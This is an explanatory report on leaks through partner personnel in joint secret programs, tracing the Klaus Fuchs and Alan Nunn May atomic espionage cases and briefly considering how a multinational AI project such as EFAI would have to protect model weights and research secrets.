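# Espionage and Leaks Through Partner Personnel in Multinational Secret Programs

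## What partner personnel are and which programs are at issue

States sometimes develop secret technology together. During the Second World War the United States, Britain and Canada pooled their work on the atomic bomb, and from the 1970s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands enriched uranium through a jointly owned company, URENCO. Each state in such a program depends on people it did not hire and often did not vet, and some of those people have given the secrets away. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist whom Britain sent to the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, passed what he learned there to the Soviet Union. A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor of URENCO, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan.

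Each state that joins a secret multinational program may raise the total risk of a leak, because it brings more people and offices, any of which might leak.

A new member may increase the number of people with access, or it may only fill posts that the leading state would otherwise have filled with its own citizens. If the number increases, so does the risk, even if the newcomers are as loyal as everyone else. If the number stays the same, the risk increases only if the newcomers have a higher leak rate (the chance that one person with access leaks in one year) than the citizens they replace. Nobody knows the rate precisely for either group, because the histories include only leakers who were caught.

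### Terms

The host state is the one that leads a joint program or holds its most sensitive sites. In the wartime bomb program, this was clearly the United States. In late 1943 it estimated the program's total cost at more than a billion dollars, while Britain spent about half a million pounds on its own effort that year (Fakley 1983, *The British Mission*). The term fits less well where the partners are near equals, as in URENCO, and there the host is best understood as the state whose site held the secret.

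Partner personnel are people who get access to a joint program through a government or firm other than the host state's. They include seconded scientists, subcontractors' employees, and liaison staff, who carry information and decisions between partner governments. The category depends on how people got access, whatever their nationality. Piccolo (2023), in *Los Alamos and the British Mission*, counts fifteen British nationals in the British team at Los Alamos and names refugees who came with it from Germany, Austria, Poland, Russia and Denmark. To the Americans, they were all partner personnel, because Britain had vouched for them. Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe were also European émigrés, but American institutions had hired them, so they count as host staff, as does Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union.

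The partner government usually vouches for its people by giving an assurance, a statement that it has cleared them, which the host accepts without a fresh check. The host has decent reasons to accept it, since a proper check on a foreigner's past would require the partner's files anyway, and an ally may take a demand for a second investigation as an insult. But an assurance can be no more reliable than the inquiry behind it, and that inquiry might have had little information about a refugee who had lived in the partner country for only a few years.

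A leak is any unauthorized escape of protected information, whether through espionage, theft, carelessness or disclosure. Espionage is the deliberate passing of secrets to another state. An engineer who leaves papers on a train has leaked without spying, and so has an official who hands a document to a newspaper because he thinks the public should read it. Most well-known historical cases are espionage, but that probably reflects what governments investigate and prosecute as much as how secrets get out, and a count of spies will miss many careless leaks.

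Two other ways of losing a secret are easy to confuse with a leak through partner personnel. One is a hack from outside, by someone who never had access. Adding members may well make hacking easier too, since more sites and networks then hold the secret, but the remedy is better computer security, and vetting the partner's staff would do little to prevent it. (If an employee opens the door for the hackers, the leak is an inside one.)

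The other is lawful technology transfer, where the host hands something over deliberately. Fakley writes that Britain gained considerably from its wartime work in America and that its later weapons program would have gone very differently without that work. An American could call this a bad bargain for the United States, but not a leak. It would be a leak if the partner passed the same information to a third state without permission, and the wartime allies wrote a rule against doing so.

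### The wartime atomic partnership

British and American scientists began to exchange results officially in the autumn of 1940. The exchange nearly stopped in 1942, after the US Army took over the American project and imposed a much stricter security system. According to Fakley, the only substantial exchange left concerned gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium, and heavy water, which slows neutrons inside a reactor. The British looked into building a bomb alone and concluded they could not finish one in time to affect the war in Europe.

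Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill ended the impasse on 19 August 1943 by signing the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), a short document on "Tube Alloys", the British cover name for the bomb project. The two governments promised never to use the weapon against each other and to use it against others only with each other's consent. They also promised to give no information about the project to third parties "except by mutual consent". Britain let the American president set the terms on which it might share in any postwar commercial benefits, and the two sides set up a joint committee to run the collaboration.

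The agreement barred the two governments from telling third parties, but a government could keep that promise and still lose the secret through one of its own employees who had decided to tell Moscow. The agreement contains no provision on who should vet the scientists, to what standard, or whether one side could see the other's files.

Even the number of members in this program is open to interpretation. The British treaty record, UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943), classes the agreement as bilateral, signed only by Britain and the United States. But Canada had a seat on the committee and housed one of the main laboratories. Anyone comparing leaks with the number of member states therefore has to decide whether to count two members or three.

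The Combined Policy Committee sat in Washington. Its first members were three Americans (the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant), two Britons (Field Marshal Sir John Dill and Colonel J. J. Llewellin) and one Canadian (the minister C. D. Howe). The committee agreed on the program of work in the two countries, kept all parts of the project under review, allocated scarce materials and plant, and settled disputes over what the agreement meant.

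The rules on sharing information differed by rank and by subject:

| Who or what | Exchange under the agreement |
|---|---|
| Committee members and their immediate technical advisers | Complete, on all sections of the project |
| Researchers in the two countries | Full, between people engaged in the same section of the field |
| Design, construction and operation of large plants | Case by case, with the committee's approval |

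These rules shaped what any one person could give away. A physicist saw one part of the work closely, while an official who served the committee might understand little of the physics, but the committee's business covered the whole program, including who would get scarce materials. Each could do a different kind of damage, and a security system focused only on laboratories will overlook the official.

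After the agreement, Britain sent a group of scientists, known as the British Mission, to join the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program. James Chadwick, the senior technical adviser to the British members of the committee, spent most of his time in Washington, where his good relations with General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, did much to make the arrangement work. About 35 British scientists joined Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley, which was separating uranium isotopes with electromagnets. Others worked on gaseous diffusion, but Britain had withdrawn all of them by the autumn of 1944. The British team at Los Alamos grew to 19, and Niels Bohr and the physicist Sir Geoffrey Taylor came as consultants under British auspices.

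The number of partner personnel is a poor measure of exposure unless one also knows what those people could see. The 19 British staff were few compared with the Manhattan Project's peak workforce of nearly 130,000, but most of that workforce built or ran plants and knew little about the weapon, while the British team worked close to the center of weapon design. The Americans kept the British out of the groups that prepared plutonium and studied its chemistry and metallurgy. Otherwise, by Fakley's account, they joined existing groups in the laboratory, and most worked on bomb assembly and on implosion, the technique of squeezing the bomb's core with explosives. Six of the 19 became heads of joint groups and a seventh headed a section.

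The Montreal Laboratory, which Britain and Canada set up in late 1942, was the other relevant shared site. British, Canadian and refugee scientists worked there on heavy-water reactors. The laboratory was outside the host state. The Americans could decide what information and material to send there, but they had much less say over its staff.

Much of what historians know about leaks from this partnership comes from Venona, an American program that decrypted Soviet intelligence cables. According to the National Security Agency's *Venona Story*, the program ran from 1 February 1943 to 1 October 1980, produced about 3,000 translated messages, and exposed agents including Fuchs, Hall and the British diplomat Donald Maclean. American analysts, with British help, were able to read many cables that should have been unreadable because the Soviets made a procedural error in using the cipher.

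Venona has limits as evidence. OSTI's *The VENONA Intercepts*, a history by the US Department of Energy, notes that only messages sent up to 1945 were vulnerable to codebreaking and that some of the people behind the codenames remain unidentified. The American government never prosecuted Hall, because it lacked other evidence against him and would not reveal Venona in open court. Counts of convicted and identified atomic spies are therefore both too low. The missing spies could have been the host's staff or a partner's, so it is hard to tell whether these counts overstate or understate the share who were partner personnel.

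Venona was itself shared with Britain, whose analysts were working on it full-time beside the Americans by 1948. OSTI reports that Soviet intelligence learned of it in 1949 from Kim Philby, a Soviet agent in Britain's secret service. William Weisband, an American linguist who worked alongside the codebreakers, had probably warned Moscow earlier.

### Joint AI projects

In this report, a joint AI project means a program in which several governments build and control advanced AI systems together and keep at least part of the work secret. Such a project would mainly need to protect its model weights and its research secrets. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the file containing them can run the model, given enough computing power, without paying for the training. Research secrets are unpublished methods for training and improving models,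 and people can carry them in their heads. A project could in principle let very few people copy the weights, but its researchers can hardly do their jobs without knowing some of the methods, which they could then leak.

As of early December 2026, no government has made public any such project involving the most capable AI models. There are proposals, including Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Middle powers also have a motive for such a project, much like Britain's in 1943. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) starts from the judgment that none of them can match American or Chinese AI capabilities alone.

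Governments have so far agreed on looser arrangements. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Such a body would inspect other people's models and build nothing itself, though its inspectors might become partner personnel of a sort if they got access to secrets. In October, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026), the United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative to speed up science with AI and widen researchers' access to advanced computing, but this too is some way from a common secret program.

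The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is the closest thing to a joint project. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland initiated it with the European Commission, and its backers launched it in Paris on 2 December 2026. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes a non-profit research laboratory with more than €1 billion in initial funding, of which private partners have committed €800 million over five years. The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, a small fraction of what the leading AI companies use. The laboratory's legal body still needs approval, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that operations are expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

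Telecompaper describes EFAI's task as work on frontier models, so the laboratory may one day compete at that level. But its founders want it to practice open science, and a laboratory that publishes its methods has fewer secrets for a partner's personnel to take. EFAI could still withhold its model weights while publishing its research. If it did, its seven founding states would have to decide whose staff could access the weights, and whether to accept one another's assurances about those staff.

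## Clearance on a partner government's word: Klaus Fuchs

A host government that accepts a partner's security assurance usually learns the partner's conclusion about a person but not the evidence behind it. British security officers had considerable evidence about Klaus Fuchs and disagreed about it for years, but the Americans who gave him access to the atomic bomb program had only Britain's conclusion.

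Fuchs was born near Frankfurt in 1911, the son of a Protestant pastor, and became an open Communist as a student at Kiel. According to a 1950 FBI summary of his case, based partly on his own statements, he went into hiding in 1933 and then left Germany on orders from the party, which wanted him to finish his education because it expected to need technically trained people after a revolution. He reached England that September, took a doctorate at Bristol and moved to Edinburgh in 1937, where he organized the sending of leaflets to Germany for the party.

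### What Britain knew and decided

In 1934, the German consul in Bristol told the local chief constable that Fuchs was a communist. Reynolds (2003), in *How atom spy slipped security net*, went through newly released files on Fuchs from MI5, Britain's domestic security service. He reports that the British did not take the tip seriously because it came from the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police. Their doubt was reasonable, since the Gestapo called a great many people communists, but the tip was true. The prime minister, Clement Attlee, told Parliament in 1950 that officials had looked into it and found nothing to support it, but Reynolds found no sign of an investigation in the files.

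Another part of the British government apparently counted his politics in his favor. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, reprints the writer Rebecca West's account of the tribunal that examined him when war broke out. She wrote that it accepted his party membership as proof that he opposed the Nazis. Britain interned him anyway in 1940, along with most other Germans, and shipped him to Canada, but let him return in January 1941.

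That spring Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist at Birmingham, wanted Fuchs for secret work on the bomb. MI5 asked the Birmingham chief constable whether Fuchs had come to notice for his political activities or associates. The chief constable replied that he had not, and Peierls vouched for him. Fuchs had also given his word that he took only a passive interest in politics. *What did you do to them Klaus?* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023), a study based on MI5's files, reports that MI5 had concerns, but Fuchs got his clearance. Britain's later assurance to the Americans therefore rested in part on what Fuchs had said about himself.

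Fuchs soon began spying, though the sources disagree on when. According to the National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*, he volunteered to the Soviets in 1942, which fits his confession, but a Soviet file cited in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* dates his first delivery to September 1941. Britain made him a citizen in August 1942, after the Birmingham police had again found no political activity.

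MI5 looked at Fuchs again in 1943. In January an informant reported that he took part in the usual propaganda work among refugees but was never prominent in it. Later that year Daphne Bosanquet, a security officer, thought it safe to leave him in his job because he had been there for some years without apparent trouble. She also thought it unlikely that he was in close touch with anyone of interest. Reynolds reports that she based this second judgment on a two-week check of his mail. A colleague, A. d'Arcy Hughes, correctly objected that a man like Fuchs would probably cause no trouble and might well be passing information to the wrong people, but his colleagues overruled him.

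The decision to send Fuchs to America was rushed. General Groves had insisted that the British clear every scientist they sent. MI5 had one day to review Fuchs's case, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Spy Who Changed the World*, an account of a biography by Mike Rossiter. On 20 November 1943 the head of US Army intelligence asked the State Department to speed up visas for Fuchs and his colleagues, who were to leave England within two days.

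Major Garrett of MI5 thought Fuchs would be "rather safer in America", where he would find it hard to meet communists. Garrett was wrong, because Soviet intelligence had arranged for a courier to meet Fuchs in New York. His view also suggests a problem with incentives. An officer who doubts a scientist can reduce his own country's risk by sending the man abroad, and the host then takes on the risk without being told of the doubt. Nothing in the system discouraged this reasoning, though Garrett may not have followed it.

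### What the Americans accepted

The Quebec Agreement had left clearance to the agencies running the project, and they relied on British assurances. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the Manhattan Project's officers did not ask what evidence or procedure supported these assurances "because the United Kingdom is a sovereign nation". Fuchs was covered by a general assurance from the British Supply Mission, which told Groves that British security had cleared all members of the British Mission before they sailed.

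The FBI could have made a second check, but it had agreed with the War Department in April 1943 not to investigate anyone connected with the bomb unless military intelligence asked. In March 1944 the FBI asked who belonged to the British Mission and received a list that included Fuchs. The Army never asked the FBI to investigate him or any other member.

Britain could still have told the Americans what it knew. But in 1944, when Fuchs was already in the United States, Garrett wrote that it "would not appear desirable" to mention Fuchs's "proclivities" to the authorities there. Britain seems to have stayed silent for years. In February 1950 Senator Brien McMahon, chairman of the Joint Committee, still assumed that the British had been unaware of Fuchs's politics, according to the press report *British Atomic Scientist Is Said To Have Given Russia Highly Secret Information* in Papers Past.

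### What he saw and what he passed on

Fuchs worked in New York from December 1943 to August 1944 on the gaseous diffusion plant that the Americans were building at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. He dealt with a laboratory at Columbia University and with Kellex, the firm designing the plant. The formal security rules there were fairly strict. Karl Cohen, who ran the laboratory's theoretical division, told the Joint Committee in 1951 that every British visitor needed a pass naming the people he could meet, the topics and the dates.

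The passes did not help much, because Fuchs needed the secrets to do his job. Kellex had to give him the number and size of the stages, the temperatures and pressures, and the planned production of enriched uranium so that he could calculate how fluctuations would affect the plant's output. Cohen thought that Fuchs understood the theory so well that he could have reconstructed the whole program from scattered pieces. Manson Benedict, who led process development at Kellex, was a little more cautious. He wrote that Fuchs did not have the detailed plans and may not have known which type of diffusion barrier the builders finally used. Benedict also judged that the British group's calculations were helpful but that none had been vital to the plant, which would mean the Americans gave Fuchs much of the design for work they could have managed without.

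Fuchs arrived at Los Alamos on 14 August 1944 and joined the Theoretical Physics Division under Hans Bethe, who later said that Fuchs "knew everything we did". The laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote that the British had complete access to all information and reports, even in areas they did not work on. Keeping them out of the plutonium chemistry groups therefore protected less than it might seem to have. Fuchs could also read the early papers on the hydrogen bomb. He was one of the few hundred people who, by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's estimate, could have given the Soviet Union sweeping information of vital importance. The committee estimated that about 200,000 people took part in the three countries' atomic work.

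In England, Fuchs had met Soviet agents every two or three months. At first he gave them only papers he had written himself, and then everything he had. In New York he gave Harry Gold, an American courier for Soviet intelligence, material mostly on gaseous diffusion. Fuchs moved to Los Alamos without telling Gold, who got back in touch only in February 1945, when Fuchs visited his sister in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They then met two or three times in Santa Fe. Gold later testified that Fuchs had told him about watching the first atomic explosion.

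Fuchs returned to Britain in June 1946 and became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the country's new atomic research center. From early 1947 he met a contact in London about every two months, and could now pass on British secrets as well as American ones. He began to doubt Soviet policy, held some material back, and stopped going to meetings about a year before his arrest. He once took £100 from the Soviets as a token of loyalty, but money does not seem to have mattered to him.

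### Later warnings and a second clearance

In *Letter From Chadwick to Peierls, about Klaus Fuchs*, Chadwick (1944) asked Peierls to make sure that Bethe did not request Fuchs for Los Alamos. He even wanted Bethe to say, if Groves asked, that Fuchs would not be especially useful there. Chadwick wanted Fuchs back in England to work on a British diffusion plant, and Fuchs had told him that he would make no real difference at Los Alamos. Chadwick was not worried about security, so the letter was not a warning that the British ignored. He felt he would have to consent if Groves agreed to a request for Fuchs, because a refusal would cause resentment and damage relations with the Americans. A partner that found it so awkward to withhold a man for ordinary reasons would have found it even harder to say that he might be a spy.

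The first real warning after the war in Europe came from captured German papers that named Fuchs. He told Gold he was very worried that the British had reached Kiel before the Russians and might find the Gestapo's file on him there. On 15 June 1945, a month before the first bomb test, the FBI's representative in London forwarded lists that the German security police had drawn up before the invasion of Russia. One entry gave Fuchs's name, birth date and birthplace, and referred to the Gestapo office in Kiel. No one connected the entry with the physicist then working at Los Alamos.

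The next warning came from Canada, where a Soviet cipher clerk defected in Ottawa in 1945. Investigators then found Fuchs's name in a notebook belonging to Israel Halperin, one of the suspects. In 1950 the Lord Chancellor, Viscount Jowitt, first denied press reports about the entry and then had to correct himself. He told the House of Lords that the Canadians had promptly shared the notebook with Britain, but that the name had not seemed significant then. This defense is partly fair, because the notebook held many hundreds of names and addresses, and most of those people were presumably innocent. But probably few of them also had a Gestapo report on file and a job at the center of atomic research.

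MI5 looked at Fuchs again in 1946, when one of its officers, Michael Serpell, argued that Fuchs's political quietness in Britain did nothing to reduce the danger. Henry Arnold, the security officer at Harwell, also had doubts late that year, and MI5 put Fuchs under surveillance for several months from January 1947. It found nothing because, according to Kassimeris and Price, Fuchs had temporarily broken off contact with the Soviets. Roger Hollis, a more senior officer, saw nothing to suggest that Fuchs was likely to be a spy, and Fuchs stayed in his post.

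That autumn the Americans cleared him a second time. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, had taken over the American program in January 1947, and the new law provided for the FBI to investigate people who would see restricted data. On 22 October a British official in Washington wrote to request clearance for Fuchs, who was coming to a conference on what the three wartime partners could declassify. The Commission granted it by letter on 7 November. It did not even ask the FBI to check its files for his name, because its policy was to accept British and Canadian clearances, as those countries accepted American ones. The FBI could not recall the Commission ever asking it to investigate a British or Canadian scientist.

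The second clearance probably did little direct harm. Robert Bacher, a commissioner who attended the conference, was sure that the talks on weapons covered nothing Fuchs did not already know from Los Alamos. At the Argonne laboratory near Chicago, Fuchs was allowed to see two instruments, both already described in a physics journal, and the pass desk logged him out after 70 minutes. But the Commission missed an easy chance to catch him. The German list had been in the FBI's files for more than two years, and the notebook entry may have been too, so a name check could have led the Americans to ask Britain about Fuchs, then head of theoretical physics at Harwell, while he was still passing secrets.

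### How he was exposed

Soviet cables decrypted by the Venona project eventually exposed Fuchs. They showed that in June 1944 an agent with the cover name "Rest" had handed over a document whose serial number began with MSN, and that he had a married sister in the United States. In August 1949 the FBI traced the series to the British Mission in New York. Fuchs had written one of the papers, MSN-12, about fluctuations in a diffusion plant, the problem the Americans had assigned to him. The FBI then searched its files under his name and found the German list, the notebook entry, and a sister in Massachusetts whose husband had belonged to the Communist Party.

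MI5 tapped the telephones and opened the mail of both Fuchs and Peierls. The surveillance produced no evidence of espionage, and the conviction rested entirely on Fuchs's confession, according to the catalogue of The National Archives. The MI5 interrogator William Skardon got that confession on 24 January 1950, after several interviews in which Fuchs had denied everything. Police arrested Fuchs on 2 February, and on 1 March a court sentenced him to 14 years, the maximum, after a trial of less than 90 minutes. *What's the Context?* (2020) notes that the arrest halted talks between the three governments.

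The Americans could not question Fuchs at first. He was a British prisoner, and the treaty with Britain did not cover extradition for his offense. British officials refused the FBI an interview, calling it unprecedented, and agreed only in May, after pressure from the State Department and Congress. The FBI complained that the delay had seriously hindered its search for his American contacts. Its agents interviewed him from 20 May to 2 June. The FBI arrested Gold a few days after the interviews began, and credited its own investigation, not anything Fuchs had told it, with finding Gold. A host that relies on a partner to vet the partner's personnel will often have to rely on it to investigate them too, at a time when the case may have embarrassed the partner.

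### Whether other arrangements would have caught him

An American check in 1943, made without British help, would probably have cleared Fuchs. He had spent most of his life in Germany, where no American could ask questions, and his landlords and professors in Britain would have repeated what they had told the British police. Watching him at Los Alamos would have misled investigators. The physicist Martin Deutsch, a former colleague, told the FBI in 1950 that the scientists had often discussed whether to tell the Russians about the bomb, and that Fuchs was the only one he knew of who took no part.

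Fuchs's sister was one lead that the Americans could have followed better than the British. A questionnaire asking about relatives in the United States would have given them her name, and the FBI might have connected her husband with the Communist Party. It is unclear whether the FBI already had that information in 1943. Even if it did, an in-law's politics would have been weak grounds for rejecting a physicist whom an ally had vouched for.

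A better test is how American officers would have responded to the British file. They would have seen the 1934 report and perhaps Hughes's objection, but they might not have acted on them. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Groves recalled in 1954 that his own security officers had reported that they "could not and would not clear him", yet Oppenheimer ran the laboratory. The Army also let in American spies, among them David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos who had joined the Young Communist League as a teenager. Communism did not always disqualify people from working for American intelligence, either. Coldspur's *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, by an independent historian, notes that in 1944 the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency, recruited Jürgen Kuczynski because he was a communist. Kuczynski had put Fuchs in touch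 with Soviet intelligence.

American investigators did sometimes find a spy when they looked. Klehr and Haynes's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* describes how the FBI and Army intelligence identified the chemist Clarence Hiskey and watched the Soviet officer who ran him. They could also be persistent with foreigners. Less than three weeks after the German list reached the FBI, Groves wrote to London for material on Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist whose attitude to security displeased him (Groves, 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945*). The Americans felt free to investigate Szilard because he worked for them directly, but they left Fuchs alone because he was Britain's responsibility.

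The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought the strains and urgency of war were probably the greatest single cause of the lapse. Haste does explain the one-day review. But 95 days passed between the Quebec Agreement and the date by which Fuchs was due to sail, and by 1951 a full American clearance took 53 days on average and cost at most $200. If London had settled the names early enough, there might have been time for a proper check of the few British scientists headed for the most sensitive work. Wartime haste also does not explain why MI5 reached the same conclusion in 1946 and 1947, when the war was over and it had months to consider Fuchs.

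MI5's judgment therefore seems the larger fault. For years its officers asked whether Fuchs was politically active in Britain, though a spy had good reason not to be. In MI5's defense, Britain had knowingly cleared a significant number of scientists with communist sympathies during the war, and there is no sign that most of them spied. A rule against clearing such scientists would have stopped Fuchs but also excluded many loyal people from the project. But MI5 could have kept him on less sensitive work, an option Hughes had in effect raised.

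Relying on British assurances made that misjudgment harder to correct. Colleagues could overrule British officers who doubted Fuchs, and the doubts then went no further, so Groves received the same assurance about him as about scientists nobody had ever questioned. Time also made the clearance look stronger than it was. Bosanquet saw Fuchs's quiet years in the job as a reason to leave him there, and in 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission asked no questions because of a British clearance. It is far from certain that the Americans would have turned him away if they had seen the file, but they had the most to lose and would at least have had the chance to refuse him.

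After the arrest, Britain brought in positive vetting, a more intrusive inquiry into the background of people in atomic work. The United States kept accepting its partners' assurances. American security officers met the British and Canadians for three days to compare standards. Gordon Dean, the Commission's chairman, then explained that the FBI could not run investigations in every foreign country and had to delegate them to services that covered the same points. In March 1950 the FBI had suggested that these services also send a written report on each person they cleared. In Fuchs's case, a common standard might have changed little, because the British inquiry had already turned up his communism by 1943, but Groves could have learned of Hughes's objection from a written report.

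## A shared laboratory in a third country: Alan Nunn May and Montreal

Responsibility for catching a spy was much less clear at the Montreal Laboratory than in the case of Fuchs, whom Britain had vouched for and the United States had let in. British security had cleared many of the Montreal scientists before they left England. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) were local but short-staffed, and could not properly screen even the Canadian government's own recruits. The US Army could bar people from its own laboratories but had no power to vet or remove anyone in Montreal.

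With this arrangement, each security service can easily assume that another is watching. Even a sound clearance can become outdated, because people may form new opinions and friendships abroad while the service that knows their history is overseas. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, worked in Canada from January 1943 to September 1945 and gave atomic secrets to Soviet military intelligence for part of that time. According to a trial report reprinted by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the British Attorney General told the court that May had not come under suspicion there.

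### Who worked at Montreal and what they could learn

According to University Affairs' *Rediscovering a secret science lab* (2021), Hans von Halban, an Austrian-born French physicist, arrived in November 1942 to build the laboratory from scratch. He brought most of his team from the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge. Besides the British and Canadians, the staff included Bruno Pontecorvo from Italy and five prominent French scientists, whom the Nuclear Museum lists as Halban, Lew Kowarski, Bertrand Goldschmidt, Pierre Auger and Jules Guéron.

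According to *The Viennese Connection* (Brown, 2009), a study based on MI5's files, these people had talked freely about every part of the work at the Cavendish. Montreal was stricter, at least formally. But a former staff member named Milner told The McGill Daily that he used to see uranium rods around the university, though that part of the work was none of his business. The separation between parts of the laboratory's work probably depended a good deal on staff not being curious.

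The Americans distrusted the laboratory's mixed staff. *Gone Fission*, the Montreal Review of Books' review of a history by the engineer Gilles Sabourin, reports that the US Army suspected many of the foreign scientists of ties with the Soviet Union and refused Goldschmidt access. *Les chercheurs français dans les projets Manhattan et Tube Alloys (1939-1945)*, Theatrum Belli's summary of a French thesis, reports that when the Americans stopped sharing information in 1942, the French lost touch with the main advances in Chicago, including the first nuclear chain reaction that December.

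Sharing resumed in early 1944, and the British physicist John Cockcroft replaced Halban as director that year. Groves let the Montreal staff learn what they needed for their own heavy-water reactor. He tried to withhold information about how the large reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium for bombs. The staff still could not enter Los Alamos.

Britain also kept Engelbert Broda, an Austrian chemist and communist who worked with the Cavendish team, away from Montreal. In May 1943 MI5 saw a "definite risk" that he would pass on whatever he learned, and by June 1944 the department that employed him had resolved not to send him overseas under any circumstances. Yet six months after MI5's warning about Broda, its officer Garrett judged that Fuchs would be safer in America, so Britain evidently had no settled policy on sending suspects abroad. Keeping Broda at home did not protect the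 secrets either. An official pointed out that most of the people working on less secret problems had gone to Canada, which left Broda closer to the more secret work.

### How Nunn May became a source

May should have been easier to vet than Fuchs. He was born in Birmingham in 1911, won a scholarship to Cambridge, took his doctorate at the Cavendish and then taught at King's College London, so British investigators could examine nearly all of his past. In February 1938 MI5 learned that he had attended a meeting of a Communist Party faction in a pub. He still joined the atomic project in the spring of 1942. Whoever cleared him may not have known of the meeting, or may have thought it unimportant because many British scientists had similar politics. Groves, who accepted the British clearance, wrote in 1946 that he was sure the British had found no sign of disloyalty.

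There are three accounts of May's recruitment, two of them his own. Igor Gouzenko, the Soviet cipher clerk who exposed him, said that May had worked for Soviet intelligence for many years. In 1949 May told Skardon, the MI5 interrogator who later questioned Fuchs, that he had been recruited a few hours before he left for Canada. Shortly before his death in 2003, he said instead that in 1942 he had been asked to assess an American report that Germany might build radioactive weapons, and had warned the Soviets through party contacts. After that, he said, they had him "booked" as a source.

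Brown considers the last account closer to Gouzenko's. MI5 came to believe that Broda might well have recruited May, partly because May married Broda's former wife in 1953, but it had no proof. If May started in 1942, he was already a Soviet source when Britain sent him to Montreal, and the joint program gave him access to American work he could not have seen in Cambridge.

The Soviets were slow to use him. According to Brown, Moscow told Colonel Nikolai Zabotin, who ran military intelligence at the embassy in Ottawa, to activate May around the end of 1944. Embassy papers suggest that Lieutenant Pavel Angelov received orders to approach May in about April 1945. Angelov called at May's apartment in Montreal, and they met several more times before May went home.

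### The Chicago visits

May had already visited the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where the Americans developed their reactors. Groves listed the visits in a March 1946 letter to Senator Bourke Hickenlooper. On 8 January 1944 May came for a meeting with 12 colleagues. He returned for two weeks in April to do a minor experiment at Argonne, the laboratory's reactor site outside the city. At the end of August he spent a few days discussing the Argonne reactor and the one planned for Canada. From 25 September to 30 October he worked with American scientists in what Groves called a highly secret new field, and wrote a research report with one of them. The field was probably uranium-233, an artificial isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, since Cockcroft noted that May had learned its properties from experiments in Chicago.

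By October 1944 May had learned more at Argonne than any other British physicist. Groves wrote to a senator that he had no reason to suspect May but did not like him to know so much, so he refused him a fourth stay, of one month, in the spring of 1945. Groves was writing just after May's arrest and had an obvious motive to look careful, but he had already been worried in December 1944. Brown found a letter from that month in which Groves suggested to Chadwick re-examining the arrangements for May's work at Argonne.

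Chadwick responded by interviewing May. In January 1945 he told Groves that May had learned nothing about Hanford and was "exceptionally reliable and close-mouthed". This gave Groves little more than May's own word. Chadwick was poorly placed to judge May because he had supervised his doctorate and was also responsible for good relations with the Americans.

May told Skardon that his superiors in Canada had also wanted more information from Chicago than the Americans meant to give. He said they unofficially told him to keep his eyes and ears open, then told him not to write down what he found because a written report could embarrass the British government. May lied to Skardon about other things, so this may be false or exaggerated. If it is true, his superiors had encouraged him to collect information beyond his task, and colleagues who saw him doing so would have had less reason to report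 him.

### What he handed over

May admitted in his signed confession that he had given Angelov a written report on atomic research and two samples of uranium. One was about a milligram of slightly enriched uranium-235 oxide in a glass tube. The other was about a tenth of a milligram of uranium-233 on platinum foil. The Soviets valued the samples enough to have Zabotin's deputy, Motinov, fly to Moscow with them.

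The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought May had probably stolen the samples from Chicago, while the Canadian royal commission thought he had possibly got them in Montreal. The dates favor Montreal, because May left Chicago for the last time in October 1944, about six months before the embassy's instruction to ask him for uranium-235.

On 9 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Hiroshima, Zabotin reported to Moscow what May had said about the bomb. May knew that the Americans had tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico and had used uranium-235 against Japan. Zabotin also reported that the magnetic separation plant in Tennessee produced 400 grams of uranium-235 a day, and that plutonium output was "likely two times greater". The word "likely" suggests that May was partly guessing. May also passed on a little information about radio-controlled anti-aircraft shells, which were unrelated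 to his work.

May claimed in 1946 that most of his information had since been published or soon would be. The Attorney General disputed this, and May's own last account undermined it. He said he had borrowed research documents from the Montreal library, many of them American, and handed them to his contact, who had them copied in Ottawa and returned them. Montreal's theorists alone wrote about 80 secret reports, which worked out much of modern reactor theory from first principles. Nobody has established which documents May lent, but if they included many of these reports, he gave away far more than his confession suggests.

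May said he had acted to make sure atomic energy was not confined to the United States, and described his actions as a contribution to "the safety of mankind". Money seems to have mattered little to him. The royal commission found that he had received at least $700 and two bottles of whisky, which he said he had accepted against his will. He did not seek to recruit others. When Norman Veall, a junior colleague, asked whether he should give the Soviets information about the bomb, May advised against it and told the embassy that Veall knew very little.

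### Gouzenko's defection and May's arrest

Gouzenko, who was 26, encoded and decoded Zabotin's messages. Because he did not want to return to the Soviet Union, he walked out of its embassy on 5 September 1945 with 109 documents. He offered them to a newspaper and the Department of Justice, but both turned him away, and the prime minister, Mackenzie King, was at first reluctant to get involved. On the night of 6 September four men from the embassy broke into his apartment while he and his family hid across the hall. The RCMP took him into protection the next day.

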